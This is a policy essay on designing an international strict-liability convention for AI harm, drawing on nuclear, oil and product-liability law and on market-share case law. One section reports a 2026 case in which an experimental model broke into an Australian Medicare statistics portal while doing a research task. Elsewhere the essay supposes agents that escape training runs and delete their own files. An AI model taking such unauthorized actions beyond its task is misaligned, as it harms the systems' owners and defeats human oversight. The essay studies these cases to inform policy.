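The convention also needs to define which prevention costs it covers. Suppose a hospital in D hears that the agent has brought down hospitals in C, and it disconnects its own systems for three days. Its systems never fail, but it has cancelled operations and paid for extra staff. The Paris Convention covers reasonable measures that people take after an incident or after an event that creates a grave and imminent threat. The 1997 convention on supplementary compensation for nuclear damage (UK Government, 2025) does the same by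 counting such a threat as an incident, but only for claims about preventive measures. Under the 1969 oil convention, preventive measures had to follow an incident, and an incident had to cause damage, so a coastal state that prevented a spill entirely could claim nothing. An AI convention should use the nuclear rule, since disconnecting a system early may be the cheapest way to limit the damage.

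Losses caused by fear alone are harder to deal with. The memorandum gives the example of a ship with a nuclear cargo that runs aground near a resort. Tourists stay away, but no radiation escapes, so the hotels get no compensation. AI harm has no physical test as clear as the release of radiation. The nearest substitute is to require that the loss result from an output or action of a covered model. This would exclude a claim by a bank that loses deposits because of a false report about a rogue agent. But if a covered model wrote the report, the claim would be covered, and drafters would have to decide whether they wanted that.

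Environmental damage is easier to define. If an AI agent opened the wrong valve at a chemical works, the Paris Convention's wording on restoration would cover the damage. Tran also lists the ecological effects of the energy used for AI computing, but these come from running data centres and belong in environmental law.

Slow social harms, such as cultural erosion or entrenched bias, should stay out of the convention. Tran describes them as diffuse, cumulative and difficult to attribute to one actor. They have no date from which a time limit could run, and a court could not easily measure any one person's loss. Gradual harm to identifiable people is different. The Future of Life Institute bill counts all deaths from one developer's models over twelve months towards its threshold for catastrophic harm, so it could cover a medical chatbot that kills patients one at a time.

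### Where the damage occurs

The 1969 oil convention applied to damage in the territory of a party, and an AI convention should do the same. A court can establish where damage occurred, such as at a hospital, more easily than where a model was running. The Future of Life Institute bill also applies wherever people could obtain or use the model, which for a popular model is nearly everywhere. Lost data needs its own rule, because a hospital in one country may keep its records on a server in another. The treaty should treat that loss as occurring in the hospital's country.

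The Paris Convention also protects some victims in countries that have not joined. A country with no nuclear installations qualifies automatically because it creates no nuclear risk for others. A country with installations can qualify by passing a liability law that is based on the same principles and offers equivalent benefits in return. Members of the Vienna system have a separate route.

Applied to AI, this rule would let D's hospitals claim even if D had not joined, as long as D had no frontier developers. Victims in A would have no such right unless A passed a similar law. The rule favours poorer countries and gives A a reason to legislate. But it weakens D's reason to join, and unless D joins, it has no duty to enforce judgments against a developer's assets in D.

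### The exceptions in existing texts

Strict liability usually leaves the defendant some defences, traditionally force majeure (an overwhelming event that nobody could have prevented), the intervening act of another person, and the victim's own fault. The treaties and the model bill treat these defences very differently.

| Cause of the damage | 1969 oil convention | Paris Convention, as amended in 2004 | Future of Life Institute bill |
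|---|---|---|---|
| War, civil war or insurrection | Excused | Excused if the incident is directly due to it | No exception stated |
| Exceptional natural disaster | Excused | Not excused | No exception stated |
| Terrorism or sabotage by an outsider | Excused if it wholly caused the damage | Not excused | No exception stated |
| Negligence by a public authority | Excused if poor upkeep of lights or navigational aids wholly caused the damage | Not excused | No exception stated |
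| The victim's own fault | Negligence or intent may reduce that victim's claim | Only gross negligence or intent, and only if national law allows | No exception stated |

According to the memorandum, the Paris rules are strict because people in charge of an installation can take precautions and potential victims cannot. War and insurrection are excepted because the memorandum considers them the responsibility of the state as a whole. Article 9 does not mention terrorism, but the memorandum says the operator is liable for a terrorist act "whatever its scale". The memorandum is only explanatory, so a defendant could still argue in court that a large terrorist campaign was an insurrection.

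Article 9 of the Paris Convention exempts nuclear operators from liability for damage caused by armed conflict or civil war, although Tran writes as if it did not. Tran correctly reports that operators remain liable for damage caused by terrorist attacks.

A developer could seek a defence similar to the oil convention's clause on navigational aids, arguing that a government testing institute had examined the model and missed the danger. The treaty should not allow this defence, because a hospital in country C has no more control over country A's institute than over the developer.

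The oil rule on victims' negligence would also let a developer contest every claim by investigating each hospital's security, since many hospitals run some outdated software. The Paris standard of gross negligence would limit these challenges to cases such as a hospital ignoring repeated warnings to disconnect the agent.

### Why the oil convention's sabotage clause is risky for AI

Suppose an extremist group uses a model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. Under a clause copied from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's text, the developer would argue that the group had intended and wholly caused the damage. If the court agreed, the victims would get nothing from the developer. The convention would then cover accidents but exclude many of the disasters that led states to negotiate it.

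The word "wholly" narrows the clause, because victims could argue that the model supplied the plan and so the attackers did not cause all of the damage. This argument seems stronger if the developer had skipped an obvious safeguard than if the attackers had got round good ones. In either case, the victims could spend years in court over the meaning of "wholly", even though strict liability is supposed to spare them an argument about blame.

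When an AI agent acts by itself, its developer might claim that the agent was the third party and that it intended the damage. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a model is not a legal person, and a developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or had intentions. A convention needs a similar provision to rule out this defence.

Leaving out the sabotage clause may not be enough to make developers liable for misuse. The bill makes developers liable for catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model, so a developer could argue that a criminal, rather than the model, caused the harm. The treaty should state that another person's deliberate misuse does not break the chain of causation.

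### Three ways to handle misuse

Under the Paris approach, the developer would have **no misuse defence** and would pay no matter who misused the model. The developer, not the hospital, decides who gets access, which requests the model refuses and how closely to monitor its use. After paying, the developer could sue the attacker, but few attackers could pay €20 billion. The main objection is that a nuclear plant can control access with a fence and a staff list, while a popular model has millions of users, some of whom will get round almost any safeguard. Insurers may refuse to cover that risk or charge a great deal for it.

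The treaty could give developers a defence if they prove that their safeguards were adequate. This would reward care and put the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence. But it would reintroduce disputes about fault, including whether meeting an official standard is enough. Victims of an attack that defeated adequate safeguards would also get nothing from the developer, even if they lost as much as victims of an attack that faced no safeguards.

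A convention could reduce a developer's liability for misuse. The developer would owe a fixed sum for any misuse, with no defence, and would owe the rest only if it failed to prove that its safeguards were adequate. Victims such as hospitals would get some money quickly, and insurers would know the minimum liability for each incident. The developer would have a strong incentive to present accidents as attacks, so it should also have to prove that an attack took place.

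Victims would clearly do best with no misuse defence. However, reduced liability is probably the better choice for a treaty that has to attract the states where developers are based, because it gives every victim some compensation without making a careful company pay in full for every crime.

The Future of Life Institute bill contains a smaller concession for open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Courts would have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Any developer can foresee that somebody will try to use a capable model for a cyberattack, but may not foresee the method or the target.

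### State-sponsored attacks and stolen weights

A government may attack a power grid through hackers who deny working for it. If a court classed the attack as hostilities, a clause like Article 9 of the Paris Convention would excuse the developer. The developer's government could help it by blaming a rival state. The evidence might be secret, and the hospital could not check the claim. The treaty should therefore require the developer to prove that the damage was directly due to armed conflict, and should treat an unattributed attack as ordinary misuse. The 1969 oil convention put the burden of proof on the shipowner, but Article 9 does not specify who bears it.

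The Paris Convention's reason for excusing war does not transfer well to AI either. A state at war may accept responsibility for its own citizens' losses, but C and D could be bystanders to a conflict between two other states. According to the memorandum, a nuclear operator excused because of war is not liable under ordinary law either, although others may be. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the hospital could be worse off than with no treaty, because it would lose any claim it had against the developer under ordinary law.

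The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's memorandum has a stricter rule for theft. An operator remains liable for damage caused by nuclear material stolen from its installation, unless another operator had taken on the liability. A similar rule would give AI developers a strong reason to protect their weights. But a thief can copy weights without limit, and the damage may come years later from a version somebody else modified.

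Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a developer whose weights were stolen apparently gets neither the five-year limit nor the foreseeability test, because theft is not a release. It could therefore owe more than a developer that gave its weights away. If a treaty gives only one of them a time limit, it should be the one that tried to keep its weights secret.

### The invented case as an accident and as sabotage

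This example assumes that the treaty makes the developer liable without a cap and that A has joined. In the accident version, the agent misreads a maintenance instruction and shuts down part of the grid. The exceptions for war and sabotage do not apply. The developer owes €20 billion if the treaty covers all the economic loss, and €5 billion if it uses the Paris definition of damage.

In the sabotage version, a criminal deliberately gives the agent false instructions. The table's figures apply if the treaty covers the full €20 billion and the fixed sum under reduced liability is €700 million.

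| Rule on misuse | Developer had adequate safeguards | Developer had inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Clause from the 1969 oil convention | Probably pays nothing | Pays nothing or €20 billion, depending on how the court reads "wholly" |
| No misuse defence | Pays €20 billion | Pays €20 billion |
| Defence that depends on safeguards | Pays nothing | Pays €20 billion |
| Reduced liability | Pays €700 million | Pays €20 billion |

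If investigators later discover that the criminal worked for a foreign intelligence service, the figures should stay the same unless the attack was part of an armed conflict. If it was, and the treaty has an exception for war, the developer owes nothing under any of the four rules. The hospital may then have no one it can realistically sue except the state that attacked it.

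## Proving that an AI system abroad caused the harm

Even under strict liability, a hospital must prove that an AI system caused its losses before it can recover them, and the best evidence may be on a foreign company's servers. A treaty can require companies to keep and disclose records, and specify what a court should presume if a company refuses. Both measures should work reasonably well against companies in treaty states, but much less well against developers in states that have not joined.

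### Three questions for the claimant

The claimant first has to identify the system that acted. A hospital's network records may show a burst of commands from a rented server, which could have come from an AI agent or from a criminal working without AI. If an agent sent them, the claimant needs to know whose model it ran on, and often which version, because developers update their models and a fault may exist in only one version.

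The claimant must then show that the system's action caused the loss. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened anyway. If the grid in C was about to fail because of a worn-out transformer, the agent's command may have made no difference to the hospital. These first two questions are about factual causation.

The last question is remoteness, which is whether the loss is too far removed from the action for anyone to be legally liable. This is easy to settle when a blackout stops a ventilator and the patient dies, but harder when the blackout delays a scan and the patient dies months later, even if every doctor agrees that the delay was fatal.

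Much of the evidence is in logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system did.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Logs of the agent's commands, account records, the model version | Developer, deployer or the company that rents out the servers |
| Did its action produce the loss? | Records from the damaged equipment, the agent's logs, a rerun of the same model version | Victim and grid company; developer for the rerun |
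| Is the loss too remote? | Proof of each step from the action to the loss; safety test records, if the law asks what the developer could foresee | Victim; developer or a government testing body for the tests |

Under ordinary negligence law, developers have a good argument that the harm was too remote for them to be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, consulted until February 2026 on a draft statement about AI harm, which the legal site Mondaq summarises. Because an AI system is not a legal person in English law, the claimant must prove that a person's or company's negligence caused the loss and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The taskforce points out that AI can find unexpected ways to achieve an objective, so a court may have to ask whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted how the system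 failed.

If a convention copied this test, developers could use the unpredictability of their agents as a defence, and much of the dispute about fault would recur as a dispute about foreseeability. A better rule would require only that the kind of loss be a foreseeable result of letting a capable agent act on other people's systems, however the agent caused it. A hospital shutdown would easily meet this requirement, and the delayed scan probably would too.

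The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has useful wording for cases where a third party contributes to the damage. Under its preamble, a company whose product is defective stays fully liable even if, for example, a third party exploited a security flaw in it.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

A case from 2026 shows how much a victim may depend on the developer for evidence. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had difficulty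 finding them, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The breach happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), according to documents that the government tabled in parliament and Information Age arranged into a timeline. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, during a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

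OpenAI said it spent the month between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He also agreed, according to Information Age, that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email.

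Australia therefore learned which system had acted only because the developer told it. It also relied heavily on OpenAI's account of what the model had done, and that account changed. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords and keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI published a statement that, according to Gibson, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company still says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Services Australia checked its own logs for anything the model had done beyond what the email described, so a victim that knows where to look isn't completely dependent on the developer.

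Nobody appears to have lost enough to justify a large claim, but even the small costs raise questions of causation. The agency's analysts worked overnight because of the breach, and a court would probably attribute that cost to it. A court may be less willing to do so for the cost of repairing the flaw, which existed before the model found it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister has also asked for the data to move to a newer platform. Australia might have had to pay for that move anyway, because the portal was outdated.

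OpenAI notified Australia without facing a claim under any liability treaty. A developer that expected to owe €20 billion would have much more reason to say nothing and let its logs expire. A convention that made developers strictly liable without also requiring them to report incidents could therefore leave some victims knowing less than they do now.

Australia has not yet closed this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review into the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and the government did not release the review's findings. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic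 told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### A duty to keep and disclose logs

Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a claimant can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The claimant must first present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim", and the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the preamble, the defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. Both requirements matter for AI because a hospital could do little with millions of lines of raw logs.

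The change is larger in some countries than in others. Companies in England and Ireland have long had to disclose evidence, at great expense, while many EU states have had very limited disclosure rules, as Taylor Wessing's *product liability directive* explains. The parties to a convention would differ in the same way, so the convention should set out the duty to disclose in full rather than leave it to national procedure.

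The directive's wording is more useful than its coverage. It compensates only individuals, so neither Services Australia nor the hospital in C could claim under it. It also excludes property that individuals use exclusively for professional purposes and data that they use for professional purposes. Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer could probably use that defence for a model that was never for sale, like the one in the Medicare case, so a convention should expressly cover internal models. The directive reaches foreign developers mainly by making their importers and representatives liable as well.

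Article 9 has two further gaps for AI. It applies only to the claimant and the defendant, so it does not cover a server company that holds the account records. And a victim that doesn't know an AI system was involved cannot present a plausible claim. A convention should let courts order disclosure from third parties and should require developers to notify victims within days. It should also define what needs reporting, rather than leaving that to the developer. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided its agents' activity at a fourth Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its own threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". That judgement may well have been fair, but the company had an interest in making it.

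Drafters also have to decide how long companies must keep their logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after a month might have found nothing. The nuclear treaties usually give victims ten years to claim, but keeping full logs for that long would be very expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Logs of public products also contain users' private conversations, which is another reason not to keep all of them for a decade. As a compromise, companies could keep full logs for two years and a much smaller record, of which model version contacted which outside system and when, for as long as victims can sue.

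Trade secrets are a manageable problem if the developer trusts the court. Under the directive, a judge can limit who sees a document, restrict access to a hearing or release only a redacted version. But a developer in country A may worry that an expert who reads its test records in C will later work for a competitor in D. The convention should therefore require each member country to enforce confidentiality orders issued by the other members' courts.

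Article 9 has no separate rule for state secrets. A government may classify the results of its own safety tests, or the logs of a model that its army also uses, and may make it a crime for the developer to hand them over. The convention could let the government provide a summary instead, but the hospital would then rely on a state that may want to protect its own company.

A developer in a non-party state can ignore a disclosure order from a court in C. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring deployers to keep their own copy of every command that an agent sends. The hospital could then get much of the evidence from the deployer in B. This requirement would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the developer was running the model itself.

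### What a court should presume

A court can also assume a fact in the claimant's favour until the defendant disproves it, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 10 of the directive the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was supposed to disclose
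- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage comes from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, for which the preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle

An agent that breaks into a government server while looking up statistics seems a good example of an obvious malfunction.

Copying Article 10 into a strict liability convention would be a mistake. Its presumption of a defect would not help the hospital, which does not have to prove one under strict liability. The hospital needs help proving that the system acted at all. The convention should provide that when a company fails to produce a log it had a duty to keep, the court presumes that the log would have shown what the claimant alleges. Article 10 already comes close to this for missing records, since the preamble treats a product without legally required logging equipment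 as breaking a safety rule.

Without limits, this presumption would let anyone who suffered a power cut sue every large developer and win against any that refused to open its files. The claimant should have to show some independent sign that the system was involved, such as traffic from the developer's servers. The presumption should also cover only what the missing record could have proved. A log might show that the agent sent a shutdown command, but not whether the hospital's generator would otherwise have worked or how much money the hospital lost.

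Developers would object that they can't easily prove a negative, since rebutting a claim might mean searching all their training runs for an attack that never happened. OpenAI's review shows how much work this can take. The company also used its own AI models to help with the review, so a court might not accept the result as independent. The objection is a better reason to demand decent evidence from the claimant at the start than to drop the presumption, because the developer chose how to organise its records and the hospital can't search them.

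The directive's other presumptions apply when the evidence is available but hard to interpret. If a product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question", the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Courts will have few earlier AI cases to help them judge what is typical. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the causal link hard to prove.

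Drafters could adapt this last rule by replacing the defect with the system's action. The claimant would still recover either the full loss or nothing. Alternatively, a court could award a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. The preamble also allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of one model version are more alike than cars from the same factory, so if a court in C found a flaw in that version, a hospital in D might not have to prove it again.

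The withdrawn AI Liability Directive was instead based on fault. Article 3 of the Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of the duty of care if the defendant disobeyed. Under Article 4, if the claimant established such a breach, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced what the AI system did, provided this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes soul-searching about over-regulation at the time, after the United States turned towards deregulation.

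The Article 4 presumption would still be useful in a strict liability convention with reduced liability for misuse. If a developer had skipped a required test, the court could presume that this made the attack possible. The developer would then owe the full loss instead of the fixed sum, unless it rebutted the presumption. The convention would need its own list of required tests for this to work against a developer whose home state requires none.

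Presumptions work better than disclosure orders for trade secrets, because a developer can choose to keep its secrets and risk losing the case. State secrets are more troubling, because a developer whose government forbids disclosure has no such choice and cannot rebut the presumption. The presumption should probably still apply. Otherwise A could protect its companies from any claim by classifying their records. A developer that loses can also press its own government to release the evidence or compensate it, while the hospital in C has no such influence over A.

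### An international fact-finding panel

The convention could also create a standing panel of technical experts to investigate large incidents. Any party could ask the panel to find out which system acted and what it did. The parties' courts would presume the panel's findings correct, but would decide remoteness and the amount of compensation themselves. This would spare C and D from investigating the same event separately and perhaps reaching opposite conclusions.

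Neither EU text provides for such a panel, but the Medicare case suggests why one might help. Australia and the United States are close allies and OpenAI was cooperating, yet on 17 September the earliest call Australian officials could arrange with the company's security team in San Francisco was five days away. A panel with named contacts at each developer and an agreed format for logs could start sooner. One obligation that Australia is considering would require AI companies to allow independent assessments of their models, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A panel could start from the results of these assessments.

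Developers might rather show their trade secrets to six experts than to opposing lawyers in several countries. But if only the experts see the evidence, neither the developer nor the hospital can properly challenge the findings, so a court may refuse to rely on them. Each side should at least be able to appoint its own expert, who can read all the evidence under a duty of confidence.

Secret government material would be harder to examine. A would insist on experts with its own security clearance, and C would be unlikely to trust them if A's government might also be liable for poor supervision. The panel could publish what it had established and state which records A had withheld. If A had not joined the convention, the panel would need A's consent to work there, but it could still examine the deployer in B and the damaged systems in C and D. A developer in A might also cooperate voluntarily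 if it expected the panel's findings to clear it.

### Proof in the invented case

Suppose the hospital's logs show that shutdown commands arrived from the deployer's servers in B. B is a party to the convention, so its courts order the deployer to disclose its copy of the agent's commands, which identifies the model and version. Records from the grid company show that the equipment was working normally until the commands arrived. The hospital has answered the first two questions without help from A. The cancelled operations and damaged equipment are not remote.

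The hospital still doesn't know why the agent did it, but it doesn't need to under a rule with no misuse defence. Under reduced liability, the burden of proof gives the developer a strong incentive to release its own evidence.

The hospital's position is much worse if the agent escaped from a training run, as in the Medicare case. There is no deployer in B, and every log of the agent's reasoning and commands is in A. Suppose the hospital can link the attack to the developer's servers, but the developer refuses to disclose anything. The court in C presumes that the agent sent the commands and orders the developer to pay the full €20 billion. If A has joined the convention, refusing costs the developer that full amount, so it would be foolish to refuse if its logs could clear it. If A has stayed out, refusing costs the developer only the €1 billion it holds in B, C and D, so a developer that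 values its secrets more than that will refuse and lose the case.

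## Dividing liability when the responsible developer cannot be identified

A court can hold missing records against a developer only if other evidence already points to that developer. Suppose instead that an agent on a rented server shuts down a hospital network in C, causes €100 million of damage and then deletes its own files. Investigators can show that the intruder was an AI agent, but models from three developers, with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, could have sent the same commands. Courts normally require proof that a defendant more probably than not caused the loss, and no developer is more than 50 per cent likely to have done so. The hospital therefore loses against all three, although one of their models certainly did the damage.

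The law is simpler when several models acted together. If one developer's agent disables the backup generators and another's cuts the power, both have caused the same loss, and English law, for example, lets the victim claim the full loss from either developer. It is harder to assign liability when a single model caused all the harm and nobody knows which one. Courts have faced this problem in drug and asbestos cases and have resolved it in different ways.

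### Paying by market share

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The drug could cause cancer years later in the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell did not know which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had sold the drug, all using the same formula, and by her account pharmacists dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

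The court started from an older case in which two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. Each hunter had to prove that the shot wasn't his or pay the full damages. The court did not apply that rule to DES, because Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 makers and the company responsible might not be among them. Instead it let her claim from companies that together had sold a "substantial share" of the drug. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

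Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the injury. The majority's answer depends on there being many victims. A company with 10 per cent of sales pays 10 per cent of every claim, so over thousands of claims it pays for roughly the damage its own pills did.

Californian litigants then argued for years about the size of the market before settling on a national one. With nearly 500 similar cases pending, the New York Court of Appeals adopted a national market from the start in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). It based liability on the risk each company had created to the public as a whole. It therefore refused to release a maker that could prove it had not supplied the particular pill, since a company should not escape liability just because its pills were easy to recognise. In both states, victims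 cannot recover the shares of any missing companies.

The New York Court of Appeals considered and rejected variations from two other states. In Wisconsin the jury assesses how much risk each company created, and market share is only one piece of evidence. Washington courts presume that the companies have equal shares and let each prove that its own was smaller. Those that can't prove their shares make up the difference.

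### Paying for the added risk

English law reached a similar result in asbestos cases. *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) concerned workers who had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after inhaling asbestos dust in more than one job. Scientists could not establish which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed claims against any employer that had wrongfully exposed the worker, because each had materially increased the risk.

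They left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a majority of the House of Lords held that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Courts could measure that risk by the length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos. In one of the three appeals, insolvent employers with insolvent insurers accounted for 83 per cent of the exposure, so the family could collect only about 17 per cent of its damages.

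Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma in the same year, so governments negotiating a convention should expect the same anger if victims of an AI disaster collect only a fraction of their losses. The principle survived for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2016, the trial judge divided the damages for another cancer according to each defendant's contribution to the risk.

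The English rule applies only if the other possible cause worked in the same way as the defendant's. Lord Hoffmann's example in Barker of a case outside the rule is a lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking may have caused. Three AI models sending identical commands would probably meet the condition. If the intruder might have been a human criminal, lawyers could argue either way, since a criminal would type much the same commands. A convention should settle the point by requiring the claimant to prove first that an AI model did the damage.

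### Making every possible maker pay in full

The Dutch supreme court (Hoge Raad) went further than either in its *DES-arrest* (1992). Six women had sued ten companies, and the court's legal adviser had recommended market-share liability. The judges rejected it because it makes victims bear the risk that a maker is insolvent or has disappeared, and forces them to sue as many companies as possible and argue about market shares.

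They relied instead on Article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code. When several people have each done something that makes them liable, and at least one of those acts caused the damage, each person must pay for all the damage unless they prove that their own act did not cause it. A DES daughter could sue a single company without identifying the rest. The company could then recover contributions from the other makers. If some of the drug came from makers that were not at fault, the others still owed the full sum, unless that would be unacceptably unfair in the circumstances.

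The women still had to prove that selling DES was wrongful and had caused their illnesses, and no court ever decided either point. According to the *DES-rapport* (2005), which set out the compensation scheme, the companies and their insurers began negotiating after the ruling. They set up a fund in 2000, and by January 2005 some 17,285 people had registered to keep their right to claim. Payments ranged from €225 to €125,000, depending on the condition. The ruling had allowed for full liability, but it led to a settlement nearly 13 years later with standard and often small payments.

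### Three developers, one of them out of reach

Suppose the developer with 20 per cent of the market is in a state that has not joined the convention and has no assets elsewhere. The table shows who bears the hospital's €100 million loss. Under joint liability, the two developers that can be made to pay are assumed to split the loss in proportion to their market shares.

| Rule | First developer (50%) | Second developer (30%) | Third developer (20%) | Hospital |
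|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | €0 | €0 | €0 | €100 million |
| Market share | €50 million | €30 million | €0 | €20 million |
| Joint liability | €62.5 million | €37.5 million | €0 | €0 |

Joint liability looks clearly better for victims and only moderately worse for developers, unless the smallest developer is the only one victims can claim against. That developer would then owe €100 million under joint liability, compared with €20 million under the market-share rule, for damage it has a one-in-five chance of having caused. It might not be able to pay, and its insurer would have to price the risk posed by rivals it had never inspected. Its home state would also have a good reason not to join the convention, since doing so would expose the company to other companies' debts.

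Either rule also requires a court in C to have power over companies that may have had nothing to do with the damage, so the convention would have to give courts that power expressly. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley*, a law journal note, examines the limits on American courts' power to impose this kind of liability.

### A small rise in a common risk

Sometimes only one AI system is involved, but it is unclear whether it or something else harmed a particular person. Suppose hospitals use a model to choose treatments for 10,000 patients, and a complication that normally affects 2 per cent of such patients affects 3 per cent. There are 300 cases instead of 200, so the model caused a third of them, but nobody can tell which ones.

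Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the model caused their illness, so under an all-or-nothing rule nobody receives anything. Under proportional liability, the developer pays every patient a third of their loss. If each of the 300 patients has lost €90,000, each receives €30,000, and the total of €9 million equals the damage the model did. However, 200 of the patients would have been ill anyway, while the 100 whom the model harmed recover only a third of what they lost.

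The all-or-nothing rule can also be too harsh on the developer. If the risk had risen to 5 per cent, the model would have caused 300 of 500 cases. Every patient could then show a 60 per cent chance that the model was the cause, and the developer would have to compensate all 500 in full, paying €45 million for €27 million of damage.

The calculation assumes that the model only adds cases, when it may also prevent some. If it prevented 50 of the usual 200 complications and caused 150 new ones, the total would still be 300, but the model would have caused half of them. Overall illness rates would not show this. Comparisons between hospitals can also mislead, because hospitals that adopt a model early may treat sicker patients.

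English courts would probably not apply proportional liability here without a new law. In *Gregg v Scott*, a 2005 case discussed in Barker, a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival. The judges refused to award a share of the damages because the same reasoning would have applied to all medical negligence. An AI system that misses a tumour would raise almost the same issue.

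A convention could allow proportional claims but exclude trivial ones. A minimum number of additional cases would be a better filter than a minimum share of cases, such as 10 per cent, because a minimum share could exclude serious harm caused by a widely used model. If a system used on 10 million people raised a risk from 2 to 2.2 per cent, it would account for only 9 per cent of the cases but would have harmed 20,000 people.

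### Where AI differs from pills

Market share was a reasonable measure of blame for DES because every maker sold the same chemical, but AI models differ in how often they do something dangerous. Suppose three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and the third developer's model is four times as likely as the others to attack a hospital network. Weighting the market shares by risk gives the third developer a 50 per cent chance of being responsible, the first 31 per cent and the second 19 per cent. If the damage were €100 million, the first developer would pay €31 million under this method, compared with €50 million under plain market shares, which take no account of its careful testing.

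The Wisconsin and English approaches both allow for such differences. New York rejected Wisconsin's because juries would have had to assess scores of companies again in each of hundreds of cases. Under a convention, a standing expert panel could make the assessment once per incident by giving each suspected model the same task many times and counting how often it attacks. Developers would have to keep copies of retired models for these tests. The results would also depend on the instructions and tools the panel gave each model, and the original agent may have deleted the ones it used.

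Drafters must also decide how to define the market. The invented figures below show how much that choice could matter when claimants cannot recover damages from the third developer.

| Measure of the market | First developer | Second developer | Third developer | Hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50% | 30% | 20% | €20 million |
| Queries | 45% | 25% | 30% | €30 million |
| Computing power used | 25% | 15% | 60% | €60 million |

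The two developers within reach would argue for dividing liability by computing power, and the hospital would argue for dividing it by number of users. None of the measures is very good. A count of users includes people who only want recipes, and a count of queries treats a one-line question the same as a task that runs all day. Computing power reflects long tasks better, but it makes an inefficient model look more dangerous than it is. New York counted only DES sold for use in pregnancy, and a convention could similarly count only the use of agents that can act on outside networks. It should count that use worldwide, because an agent can attack C from anywhere.

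Dividing liability by market share is easier for AI in one respect, because an AI incident often has a known date, whereas DES claimants had to reconstruct a market from a generation earlier. The convention could require developers to report confidentially every few months how much their systems are used, so that the figures exist before anyone has a reason to dispute them.

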